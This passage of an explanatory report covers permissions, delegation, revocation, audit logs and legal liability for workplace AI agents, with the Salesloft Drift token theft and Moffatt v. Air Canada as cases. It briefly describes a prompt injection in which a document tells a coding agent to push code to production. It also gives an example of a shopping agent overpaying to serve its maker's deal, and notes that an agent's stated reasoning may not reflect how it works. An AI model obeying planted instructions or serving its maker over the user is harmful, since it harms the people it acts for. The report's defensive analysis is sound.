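Priya, another invented colleague, emailed Dana a hotel bill. She never agreed to let Dana print it, show it to an auditor, or have an agent read it, though she would probably expect the first two. Asking whether she consented therefore doesn't separate the uses she would accept from those she wouldn't.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting where the information was shared, such as a clinic, a family or an office. Describing a flow takes five details: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or in return for payment. Changing any one of these can break the norms, even if the information was never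 secret.

The table applies the theory to Priya's bill in an ordinary office. Another office might have different norms.

| Flow | Recipient | Terms | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya emails the bill to Dana | Dana | To get her money back | Yes |
| The agent records a claim | Finance staff | To get her money back | Probably |
| The agent tells Lee what she spent | A curious colleague | None that Priya would recognise | No |
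| The agent compiles her trips for her annual review | Her manager | To judge her performance | No |

The second row is marked "probably" because the agent also sends the bill to OpenAI's servers. Priya presumably accepts that the company's mail provider handles her messages. Whether she would accept OpenAI handling them depends on what people in her office expect, and expectations about agents are still forming. The theory gives less guidance where norms are unsettled, but it allows a new practice to break an old norm if the practice serves the purposes of the setting better. Dana could argue that people who email receipts want their money quickly and that the agent helps with that, but she couldn't make a similar argument about the annual review.

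The company can change what people expect by announcing that an agent reads receipts, and limit what the agent sees by giving it a separate address for receipts. Priya can't easily refuse if she wants her money back, so the announcement doesn't establish her consent. The announcement also comes too late for the older messages in Dana's mailbox, and the hotels and suppliers who write to her won't see it. Data-protection law adds further duties, regardless of what colleagues expect.

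### Handing work to a second agent

Suppose the expense agent passes difficult receipts to a receipt checker, which looks for duplicates among earlier claims. The checker passes foreign receipts to a translator that an outside company runs. If the expense agent gave the checker its mail token, the checker could do anything in Dana's mailbox that ChatGPT can.

The usual remedy is attenuation, a rule that each onward grant may be no larger than the one before it. In practice, it should shrink to what the next job requires. Here is the chain with its scopes:

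| Who holds the permission | Scopes |
|---|---|
| Dana | mail.read, mail.send, claims.read, claims.write, payments.release |
| Expense agent | mail.read, mail.send, claims.read, claims.write |
| Receipt checker | mail.read, claims.read |
| Translator | mail.read |

When one agent delegates to another, the second can receive only the scopes that it requests and the first already holds. Suppose the checker holds mail.read and claims.read, and the translator asks it for mail.read and mail.send. The translator gets only mail.read. Dana and the expense agent can both send mail, but the checker can't, so it can't pass that permission on. The same rule can apply to amounts and times. If the expense agent's permission covers claims up to $500 and ends at six o'clock, the checker's can't cover $600 or last until seven.

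Every step in the table obeys the rule, but the translator can still read Dana's entire mailbox when it needs only one attachment. Attenuation stops a grant from growing, but someone still has to narrow it. The checker could instead send the translator the attachment without any mail permission. That would be much safer for the mailbox, but it would still disclose the receipt to an outside company, which no rule about scopes can undo.

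Software also needs a way to tell which of two permissions is smaller. Ibrahim and Li (2026) note in *Overlaying Governance* that this depends on the field the agent works in. Permission to read mail is plainly smaller than permission to read and send it. But "mail from the last 30 days" and "mail with attachments" each include messages that the other leaves out. An agent that holds one of these permissions can pass on only the part of the other that overlaps with its own.

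Agents can also exceed a shared limit together even when each stays within its own. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one, and together they buy two. To prevent this, each purchasing agent would have to reserve part of the shared allowance before acting, and the system would have to check the allowance and reserve from it in a single step so that two agents couldn't claim the same item.

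Retries can also push an agent past its limit, because a purchase that times out may already have gone through. Services often prevent duplicates by giving each operation an identifier and ignoring repeats. But a language model may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or switching to another tool, and the service won't recognise the new attempt as a repeat.

Dana could avoid these problems by forbidding onward delegation. One of Ibrahim and Li's types of delegation has a depth limit, *K*, and when *K* is 0, the agent can't pass its permission on. The expense agent above would need a limit of 2, one step to the checker and another to the translator. Ibrahim and Li also describe delegations that last a fixed time, apply only under certain conditions, or need several people's approval. Requiring several approvals would suit an agent that reads files belonging to both finance and HR.

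### What a token records about the chain

OAuth can record a chain like this one. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets software trade one token for another that it can use elsewhere. The new token can name everyone in the chain by placing one "act" entry inside another. The translator might present this one to Dana's mail provider:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
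  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translator",
    "act": {
      "sub": "receipt-checker",
      "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" entry names the translator, which is making the request. The innermost names the expense agent, which acted first.

Under the standard, a service that receives the token, such as the mail provider, must base its decision only on the top-level entries and the current actor. The earlier actors in this history are "informational only". If the company has banned the receipt checker, the mail provider still isn't supposed to refuse the request because the checker is listed as an earlier actor. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, could have refused the exchange. An optional "may_act" entry in a token, naming who may act for Dana, would help the server decide.

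The record in "act" also leaves out the constraints that applied to each actor at each step, as Liu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026) observe in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*. The authorization server writes the chain alone, without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. An auditor reading the token above would learn that the receipt checker took part, but not that its grant allowed it to read claims and not to write them.

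The exchange also doesn't guarantee that permission narrows as it is passed on. The standard suggests narrow scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but the server applies its own policy.

Several people have proposed repairs. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the path across successive token exchanges. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token that lists the tools an agent may use and the inputs it may give them. The token's holder can make a copy with equal or narrower permissions without contacting the server. A similar proposal from September, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), would let a service verify that no step had enlarged the permission.

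The IETF has not made any of these individual drafts a standard. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a delegation chain of more than one step. They also reported that the US standards agency, NIST, had published a concept paper with five focus areas but no implementation guidance. A company that wants attenuation today must therefore rely on its own authorization server or on the agent platform.

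### Checking the chain at the moment of use

A token records what someone had allowed when the server issued it. Ibrahim and Li of Huawei would instead keep permissions in a live graph and check it at every request. In the graph, people, agents and files are points linked by relationships such as "Dana can view this folder" or "Dana has delegated to this agent".

An agent may open a file only if there is an unbroken chain of delegation to it from a person who may open that file, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation, or scope, that the file belongs to. In one example, Bob can view a folder of engineering documents and delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent also has a session in the engineering scope, so it can view the folder. When the hour is up, or someone removes the session from that scope, the agent's next request fails without anyone having to track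 down a token.

Dividing permissions among agents limits the damage from a prompt injection but doesn't remove the risk. For example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives a second agent permission to read documents and a third permission to change code. A document contains a malicious instruction to push the code to the live product. The reading agent may treat the instruction as legitimate, but it has no permission to touch the code. The coding agent could still push the code if the planner passed the request on and the coding agent's own permission covered it.

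Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, no agent gets access unless some person has that access, a valid chain leads from the person to the agent, and the agent is in the right scope. The proof doesn't show that each agent in the chain has less access than the one before. They leave the definition of "less" to whoever designs the rules.

They also measured how much the extra checks slow a system down, using synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. They compared the ordinary permission system with one that included agents across 13 test cases, the largest with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships. Each test had 1,000 operations, and in the version with agents, a fifth of these changed the graph, as would happen when people keep creating delegations.

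| Measure | Result with agents included |
|---|---|
| Median time for a check | Under 7 milliseconds in every case, at most 1.32 times the ordinary system |
| Mean time for a check | Up to 2.2 times the ordinary system |
| Median time for a change | 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds |
| Memory | 0.95 to 1.2 times the ordinary system |

A minority of slow checks, mostly in the larger cases, raise the mean above the median. Even these delays would be minor for an agent that takes several seconds to answer a question. The tests are good evidence that the method is fast enough, but they didn't include real agents, real attacks, or people deciding what to delegate.

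The harder requirement is that every request pass through software that consults the graph. A company could arrange this for its own systems, but Dana's mail provider and accounting vendor would each have to agree to it. Otherwise, the company would have to route every request through its own gateway.

### Agents that serve a whole group

Dana's agent in the Slack channel raises a different problem because it answers several people at once. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation found no popular protocol for such agents. It gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permission, so it may reveal salaries that the officer can see but most people in the channel can't.

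According to the paper, the missing piece is a standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that everyone in the channel shares. In the earlier example, Dana could open 400 files and Lee 150, with 120 in common. If they were the only people in the channel, the agent could use those 120. The intern can open ten files. If Lee can open four of those ten, adding the intern to the channel would leave the agent with four. In a channel of 30 people, the agent might be able to use only what is open to everyone, such as the holiday calendar.

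An agent can check the permissions of everyone in a conversation before it answers, but someone who joins later may be able to scroll back and read the answer.

Ibrahim and Li's model would give a shared agent more access than this. If Dana and Lee both delegate to the agent, it may open any file in its scope that *either* of them can open, which is 400 + 150 − 120 = 430 files. That makes sense for an agent running separate errands for each of them, but it is wrong for a shared channel. The IETF drafts don't address this problem either, since they cover how permission passes down a chain of agents, not the permissions of the people in the channel.

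South's paper suggests that finer access rules based on people's attributes could help, but warns that they are complicated to implement. For now, a company can avoid the calculation by choosing a fixed set of files for the channel, as the finance team did for BudgetBot.

### What stops when someone withdraws access

Dana can withdraw her mail permission at the mail provider or disconnect the mailbox in the agent platform, but the effects may differ. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out a standard way for an application to notify the provider that it no longer needs a token. If a platform only deletes its own copy of the token, the grant stays valid at the provider, and Dana may not realise that it exists. She could check the provider's list of connected applications to see whether the grant is still active.

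Even a proper revocation may take time to work. Providers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens. Some access tokens contain everything a service needs to validate them, so the service accepts them without checking with the provider that the grant still stands. An agent with a one-hour token could keep reading for up to an hour after Dana cancelled her permission.

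An hour is a long time for software. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for the delay with a simple formula:

late operations = *v* × (TTL + δ)

Here *v* is the number of operations per minute, TTL is the token's lifetime in minutes, and δ is the delay in minutes before notice of the withdrawal arrives. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute with a 60-minute token and a five-minute delay could make 20 × 65 = 1,300 calls after the withdrawal. South's white paper recommends limiting the number of operations as well as the time. If Dana's agent had permission for only 50 calls, it could make at most 50 after a late revocation.

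Handing work to other agents makes the delay worse. Under the token exchange standard, cancelling the old token doesn't cancel the new one issued in exchange for it unless the provider has built that in. The translator could therefore keep its access after the expense agent had lost its own. Tokens that agents narrow without contacting a server are even harder to withdraw, because the server may have no record of the narrower copies.

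Some newer proposals would notify systems faster when permission is withdrawn. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify others of a security event almost immediately. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request to cancel all of a user's tokens. An employer's identity provider could send this request when someone's account is at risk.

None of this brings back what the agent has already taken or done. The table follows several ways of withdrawing access in Dana's company.

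| Withdrawal | What it stops | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Dana cancels the mail grant | New reading and sending, at the latest when the current token expires | Copied receipts, summaries, recorded claims, tokens that other agents hold |
| Dana removes Lee from the agent | His requests to it | Answers he has saved or forwarded |
| The accounting vendor cancels a token | New requests with that token | Requests that it has already accepted |
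| A page's owner removes Lee from the page | His direct access | The same content through an agent |

Zhou and Zhang explain that once an agent has submitted a request, cancelling the agent's credential doesn't cancel the request. Suppose the agent has asked the accounting system to release a payment and the connection times out. If Dana then revokes the agent's access, it can't try again, but the payment may already have gone through. She has to check the payment's status in the accounting system, and until she has confirmed it, she should treat the money as spent.

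Notion acknowledges the problem in the table's last row. Someone whom the owner removes from a private page may still be able to learn its contents by asking a Custom Agent that can read it. Notion tells owners who want to block someone completely to remove either the agent's access to the page or the person's access to the agent. Removing the agent's access would also stop it from answering everyone else's questions about the page, and the owner may not know who can use the agent.

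Summaries are easier to miss. If the agent has included Priya's hotel bill in a monthly report, the report's readers can still see that information after the original bill is removed. To withdraw the information as well as the access, the company would need a record of what the agent had made from each source.

### When two people have authorised the same agent

Suppose Lee's travel agent also uses the receipt checker, and both it and Dana's expense agent have authorised the checker to read the expense policy. If Dana's agent withdraws its authorisation, should the checker lose access to the policy?

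Liu, Yu and Jiang would let it continue. Under their rule, an agent keeps its permission as long as one valid path still leads to it from someone entitled to grant it. The agents that should lose permission are:

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *R*)

*G* is the graph of who has authorised whom, *R* is the set of withdrawn links, and "reach" means every agent that a valid path leads to. The formula gives the agents that had a valid path before the withdrawal but have none now. If only the expense agent withdraws, Lee's path still reaches the checker and, through it, the translator, so neither loses the policy. If the travel agent also withdraws, both lose it.

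Simpler rules can stop too much or too little. A rule that cuts off the checker and everything below it would stop Lee's work because of Dana's decision. A rule that follows the links only inside Dana's company would stop the checker but miss the translator, which belongs to someone else.

A system must also calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. Either withdrawal above, made alone, removes no agents because the other path survives. A system that added the two separate results would therefore remove none, when it should remove two. Liu, Yu and Jiang tested this approach on random graphs, using nearly 40,000 sets of two to four withdrawn links. Adding the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

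Liu, Yu and Jiang also replayed 500 runs of agents built in LangGraph, a programmers' framework. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had a second source of permission, their rule always preserved the agent, while the simple cascade always cut it off. In 880 cases where the affected agents crossed into another organisation, a rule confined to one organisation always missed some of them. These results follow almost directly from how each rule works, and the 500 runs repeat only 25 set-ups. They are useful mainly for showing that software can apply the rule and verify the result from signed records. Liu, Yu and Jiang leave to others the problem of notifying every service of a withdrawal on time.

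The rule has to apply to each permission separately. Lee may maintain the checker's access to the expense policy, because he can open the policy himself, but not its access to Dana's mailbox, which only ever came through Dana. A record of only whether the checker was "authorised" wouldn't show this difference.

It also fits only decisions that either person could make alone. If an agent needs approval from both finance and HR, losing either approval should end its access, and Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that such policies need a different formula. The rule also fails when the owner of the private Notion page removes Lee, meaning to end all his access. The path through the agent remains, and a rule based on surviving paths would count it as valid because the graph records only the removal of one link.

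### Agents whose builder has left

Dana might also leave the company. Microsoft calls an agent "orphaned" when its owner has left or the company has disabled the owner's account. Orphaned agents may keep answering questions and reading data with nobody responsible for updating them. Microsoft lists them among its ten common faults and offers a ready-made search for agents whose owners' accounts are disabled. An administrator can quarantine an agent while deciding whether to delete it or find it a new owner.

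An unused agent can also be a risk. If Dana published an agent last year and everyone has forgotten it, people can still call it, and any action that uses her credentials may still work. Microsoft's inventory can reveal such agents if someone checks it.

In Notion, a Custom Agent instead stops running after seven days without an owner, according to the permissions page, which describes the beta version. An administrator can find the agents of people who recently left and transfer them to someone else. If Dana had built her agent in Notion and nobody noticed that it needed a new owner, it might run for one more Friday and then stop. Her colleagues would find out it had stopped when their claims no longer appeared, which is inconvenient but safer than having the agent continue with nobody watching it.

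The deadline would be awkward for an agent that runs once a quarter, since the agent could stop weeks before anyone noticed. A warning to its users would help.

An agent that gets a new owner may no longer need all its access. Suppose Lee takes over Dana's agent, which can read ten HR files that Dana needed for checking payroll costs. Lee doesn't check payroll costs, so the transfer is a good moment to remove the agent's access to those files, and to replace any connection that still runs on Dana's personal account. South's white paper goes further and treats an agent as a kind of employee, whose departure should follow a set procedure. The company would delete the agent's identity, cancel its credentials, notify every connected service and hand over anything the agent owned. The paper warns that cancelling a credential while leaving the agent registered creates a dormant threat, because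 the trust relationships behind the credential survive.

### The theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens

Everything Dana and her company do to manage permissions assumes that whoever stores the tokens keeps them safe. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, failed to do so in August 2025. It owned Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had put on their websites. Customers had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

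According to Salesloft's investigation, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in September, intruders got into the GitHub account where the company kept its code. They downloaded material and added a guest user, and between March and June they also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took the customers' tokens.

From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, The Hacker News (2025) reported that month. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The theft also affected the people whose details were in those companies' Salesforce records, most of whom had probably never heard of Drift.

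The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce accepted them and the intruders didn't need to find a flaw in it. According to Çelebi (2025), the data they took included passwords, keys to Amazon Web Services and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Because people had left these credentials in sales records, permission to read the records became a possible way into other systems.

In its first warning, on 20 August, Salesloft announced a security issue in Drift and asked customers to reconnect it to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the alert didn't mention that anyone had already stolen the tokens. A customer who followed the instructions would have cut off access through the old tokens without knowing to check for stolen data. Google publicly warned about the theft six days later.

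Google then widened the warning in a 28 August update to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reporting that the theft went beyond Salesforce and included tokens for Drift Email. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as potentially compromised. Salesforce and Salesloft cut off Drift's access, Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace, and Salesloft took the product offline in September.

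Cancelling the tokens stopped anyone from using them to copy more records, but it couldn't recover the records already copied or change the passwords in them. Each customer had to work out which credentials had been in its own data and replace them. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft still hadn't explained how the intruders reached the tokens or why the company had stored them in that cloud environment.

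Drift's customers had chosen to connect it, and even those who managed their own accounts perfectly could have lost data. OpenAI is in a similar position with Dana's mailbox, since its servers use her token every Friday. Customers can't inspect a supplier's storage, but they can reduce what a thief would get from it by granting narrow scopes, keeping passwords out of ordinary records and disconnecting products they no longer use. A company that had tried Drift once and left it connected could lose as much as one that used it every day, whereas revoking the grant in July would have left the intruders with a useless token.

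## Who is accountable for what the agent does

After the Drift theft, each customer had to work out from its own records what the intruders had taken. Dana's company would face a similar job after an ordinary mistake. Its accounting system might show that at 10:14 on Tuesday somebody paid a hotel $6,400 for a $640 bill. The company would have to look in more than one place to find out who asked for the payment, who built the agent that made it and who approved it.

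### What the logs record

The accounting system logs the account that made the payment. Which account that is depends on the credentials the agent used.

| Credentials | Name in the accounting system's log | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| User's | Lee | Dana wrote the instructions |
| Builder's | Dana | Lee asked for the payment |
| Agent's own | The agent or a service account | Both Lee and Dana |

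South's white paper recommends delegated credentials, which would let the log record both the person and the agent. Some services already identify agents. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, the code-hosting service marks each action by its Copilot agent as an agent's. If the action came from an agent session, GitHub also adds that session's identifier, so an investigator can go straight from a change in the code to the session that produced it.

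The agent platform's log fills many of the gaps. Elastic, which makes log-search software, publishes the list of fields in OpenAI's log of workspace agents. For each run, the fields can record whether a person or a schedule started it, and what message that person typed. For each connector call, they can record the action and whether it succeeded. In Elastic's sample record, a user called Alice Martin publishes a "Sales Ops Agent" that has read-only access to Salesforce and an approval setting of "never".

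According to Notion's *Audit log* page, the log, available on the Enterprise plan, lists a Custom Agent's edit under the agent's name and includes the person who triggered the run in the event's metadata. The log also records changes to the agent's instructions, connections and sharing. Notion promises a "full history" of agents' actions on its permissions page, which dates from the beta period, but according to the *Audit log* page, the log excludes what an agent did during a specific run.

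The log is therefore more useful for investigating changes than disclosures. If BudgetBot edits a budget, the edit appears as a page event. If it tells the head of marketing what engineering spends, the log shows that she started a run and that it finished, but probably not what it told her. To find that, the finance team would have to look in the agent's chat history.

### Joining the records

To trace the hotel payment through ChatGPT, an investigator at Dana's company could proceed as follows:

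1. Find the payment in the accounting system and note the time, amount and account.
2. Find the matching connector call in OpenAI's agent log. The two systems may share no identifier, so the investigator may have to match them by time and action.
3. Use the call's run identifier to find what started the run. Here it was a message from Lee.
4. Use the version identifier to find who published that version of the agent, and with what instructions.
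5. Look up the connection's identifier in OpenAI's separate log of app connections, to see who connected the accounting system.

Finding out who approved the payment is harder. Elastic's list has one field for the agent's approval setting and another for whether a call needed someone's input before it ran, but no separate field for who gave that input. If ChatGPT did request approval, the request presumably went to Lee, who was running the agent.

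The records may also have expired. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* states that the company keeps these logs for 30 days and that customers must download them to keep them longer. If Dana connected the accounting system in June and the mistake happened in December, the record of that connection is gone unless her company saved a copy. The investigator can still check the agent's configuration, but somebody may have changed it since the payment. Notion keeps its audit log for up to a year, and GitHub lets administrators review 180 days of agent activity.

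The company can't tell from even a complete set of logs whether Dana was allowed to let an agent pay hotels. That depends on what her manager agreed to, perhaps in an email or a conversation. Otsuka and colleagues identify the same gap in MCP, where a tool call includes no verifiable reference to the consent or policy behind it. The model's account of its reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can read the intermediate steps an agent writes down, but that these may not reflect how it operates. If the agent wrote "Lee is authorised to request payments", the company would still have to check whether that was true.

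### When an employee's agent commits the company

The law already has rules for when one person's actions bind another. In the United States, the standard summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. An agency relationship exists when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act for them and under their control, and the agent accepts.

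The principal and the agent must both be legal persons, and the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. So Dana is legally the company's agent, and the software she built is her tool. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) add two reasons for not treating software as a human agent: it never agrees to serve anyone, and the law can't discipline it with fines or prison.

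Dana has *actual authority* to do what she reasonably believes the company wants, based on what it has told her or otherwise indicated. This covers details nobody spelled out. In Riedl and Desai's example, someone tells an agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and may have to pay the extra $50. Dana's manager agreed to let her automate the recording of claims, so she could reasonably choose how to label the receipts, but not conclude that the software was also allowed to release payments.

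The company can be bound even without actual authority. Suppose Dana, without asking anyone, also has her software answer suppliers from the finance department's address. A hotel chases an unpaid bill, and the software agrees to a 5% late fee. Dana has no permission to agree to late fees, but the hotel doesn't know that. Under the rule of *apparent authority*, the company is bound if the hotel reasonably believed that the sender could agree to the fee and that belief came from something the company did. The company put Dana in the finance department and let her deal with suppliers from that address, which would help the hotel's case.

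The hotel's belief that the software had permission must be reasonable and must come from the company's conduct, so a message from the software claiming permission wouldn't be enough. A 5% late fee is ordinary, but a hotel offered $50,000 for a $500 bill should have checked with the company.

The company can also approve the deal afterwards, which is called *ratification*. If the finance director learns of the late fee and pays it without objecting, the company has probably accepted the agreement as if it had authorised it from the start. The director generally has to know the important facts, so paying a batch of invoices without noticing the fee might not count. An employer that discovers an unapproved agent should therefore review the agent's outstanding promises before continuing to benefit from them.

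These rules determine whether a deal binds the company. If the software harms an outsider, for example by sending a guest's bank details to a stranger, the company may be liable because Dana was careless while doing her job. Building the software without permission may still count as doing her job, since employers are often liable for work that employees do in a forbidden way. Under the Restatement, a principal is also liable for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt proposes a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

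The supervision rule covers only foreseeable harm, however, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, which are hard to predict. A company could argue that nobody foresaw the particular mistake, but almost anyone could foresee that an agent able to release payments would eventually pay the wrong amount.

According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), control requires that a principal be able to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. Dana can do all of this with her software, but her employer can do it only if it knows the software exists. An inventory of agents therefore helps with control as well as security.

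*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews this debate and objects that it relies heavily on the common law and leaves out other legal systems. A company in France or Germany would have to look to that country's civil code for the rules on representation, so the late-fee example might have a different outcome there.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and the law since

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot, came from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid 1,630.36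 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers didn't have to check one part of it against another. The tribunal also found negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, reasonable care, failed to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. The flights would have cost $979.48 with the discount, so the tribunal awarded Moffatt the extra $650.88 paid, plus interest and fees.

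Sookman (2024), a lawyer, reads *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. That seems right, and the decision is a limited precedent because a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Air Canada had also put the chatbot on its own site, whereas Dana's employer could say that it never chose to let her software write to hotels. The hotel would then need the argument from apparent authority or from Dana's job.

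Newer law also makes it harder to blame the software. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that someone else shares the fault. The Ninth Circuit likewise treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool.

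Suppliers can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's recruitment software discriminated against them. A federal court in California allowed them to argue that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used the software to screen applicants, and in May 2025 it let an age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of a larger group. The court did not find Workday liable in either ruling, but the rulings suggest that a supplier whose software takes over part of an employer's decision may have to answer for that decision.

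New EU product-liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under them for injury and some damage to property and data, so the rules wouldn't help Dana's company recover an overpayment. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Courts can still apply the ordinary rules on contracts, negligence and employment, as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case.

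### Roles under EU data-protection and AI law

If Dana's company is in the EU, two more laws give it duties that depend on its role. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system (or has one developed) and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work.

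| What Dana's agent does | The company's role under the GDPR | The company's role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Records employees' receipts | Controller | Deployer |
| Processes receipts for a client company | Usually processor for the client | Possibly provider |
| Scores employees' conduct for annual reviews | Controller, with a new purpose to justify | Probably provider of a high-risk system |

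On a business plan, OpenAI is normally the company's processor, under a contract the GDPR requires. Dana doesn't become a controller by building an agent for her job. But if she used it to look up a colleague's trips out of curiosity, she could become responsible for that use herself. If she forwarded receipts to a personal ChatGPT account, her employer would still be responsible for the data but would have no processor contract covering that account.

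If the agent emails Priya's medical letter to a stranger, the company normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An employee who hides an unapproved agent may delay reporting a leak, and the company may then miss its chance to limit the harm.

Under the AI Act, an employee who changes the purpose of her no-code agent can make her employer a provider. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and recording receipts is not a high-risk use, but the Act lists evaluating workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. Article 25, which Kolt cites for its duties on those who substantially modify a system, also covers anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That person takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation, risk management and human oversight. Dana could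 change the purpose with a few sentences. The Act makes an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not when the system profiles people, as an agent that scored employees from their travel records would.

It isn't settled whether the company would take on these duties if Dana built the agent without permission. The Act applies to whoever uses a system "under its authority", and the company could say it never authorised this one. That argument would be weak if her manager had used the scores in Priya's review.

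The Act's transparency duties took effect in August 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues. One requires providers to make sure that people dealing directly with an AI system know they are doing so, unless this is obvious. A company that lets an agent write to hotels under the company's own name should therefore have the agent identify itself as an AI. The high-risk duties originally had the same date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for workplace uses to as late as December 2027. An employer should check the final timetable before relying on the delay.

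### What contracts shift to the customer

Suppliers use contracts to limit their liability. Business software contracts commonly make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its accounts and for checking a model's output before relying on it. They also tend to exclude indirect losses and cap the supplier's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If Dana's company paid $25 a month for each of 200 employees, that cap would be $60,000. If the company could show that the supplier had broken the contract, that would cover the hotel's overpayment but little of a leak that cost $2 million.

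Connectors add more contracts. An agent platform's terms usually refer customers to the connected service's terms for whatever happens on that service, and an independent developer may offer a free MCP server "as is", with no promise that it works. When a payment goes wrong, the platform can blame the connector, the connector's developer can blame the model, and both can point out that Dana wrote the instructions. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem", in which several parties contribute to a harm and it is hard to decide how much responsibility each should bear.

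The product documentation divides the work in the same way. OpenAI's security overview leaves administrators to plan how they will reverse an agent's actions and respond to incidents. A customer that has trouble exporting its logs through a partner's product must contact the partner first, and the partner contacts OpenAI if necessary. This is reasonable for technical support, but it could use up several of the 30 days for which OpenAI keeps the logs.

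A contract between Dana's company and OpenAI doesn't bind the hotel or Priya, who never agreed to it. A company may also fail to prove the terms it relies on against its own customers. Air Canada claimed that its tariff conditions protected it, but that defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant part of the tariff.

### Who should answer

Some people would hold the builder accountable first, which works better for deliberate misuse, such as telling the agent to collect colleagues' medical letters, than for other harm. Dana chose the connectors, wrote the instructions and decided when the agent should ask before acting, so making her answer for what it does would give her a direct reason to be careful. However, her employer gets most of the benefit, and she can't see inside the model or afford a large loss. The research on shadow IT also suggests that employees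 who fear punishment will hide what they build.

There is a stronger case for holding the employer responsible, because it profits from the work, can train builders and restrict connectors, and can buy insurance. An outsider can also sue one party without having to work out the company's internal arrangements. But an employer can't supervise an agent it doesn't know about. If the employer always bears the whole loss, OpenAI and the accounting vendor have less reason to fix a dangerous setting, although they could still lose customers over it.

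Supporters of platform liability can point out that one change to a default setting protects thousands of companies. OpenAI also knows more about its models' failures than Dana does. The case is strongest when the platform has its own interest in the result. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The user would have no way of knowing about the cheaper offer.

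It is hard to hold OpenAI responsible for ordinary office mistakes because it doesn't know that Dana is allowed to record claims but not pay them. If it had to cover every such mistake, it might remove useful actions or charge everyone more. Kolt also warns that holding agents built for a particular field to a higher standard of care could discourage well-resourced developers from building them, and leave that work to companies that would do it less safely.

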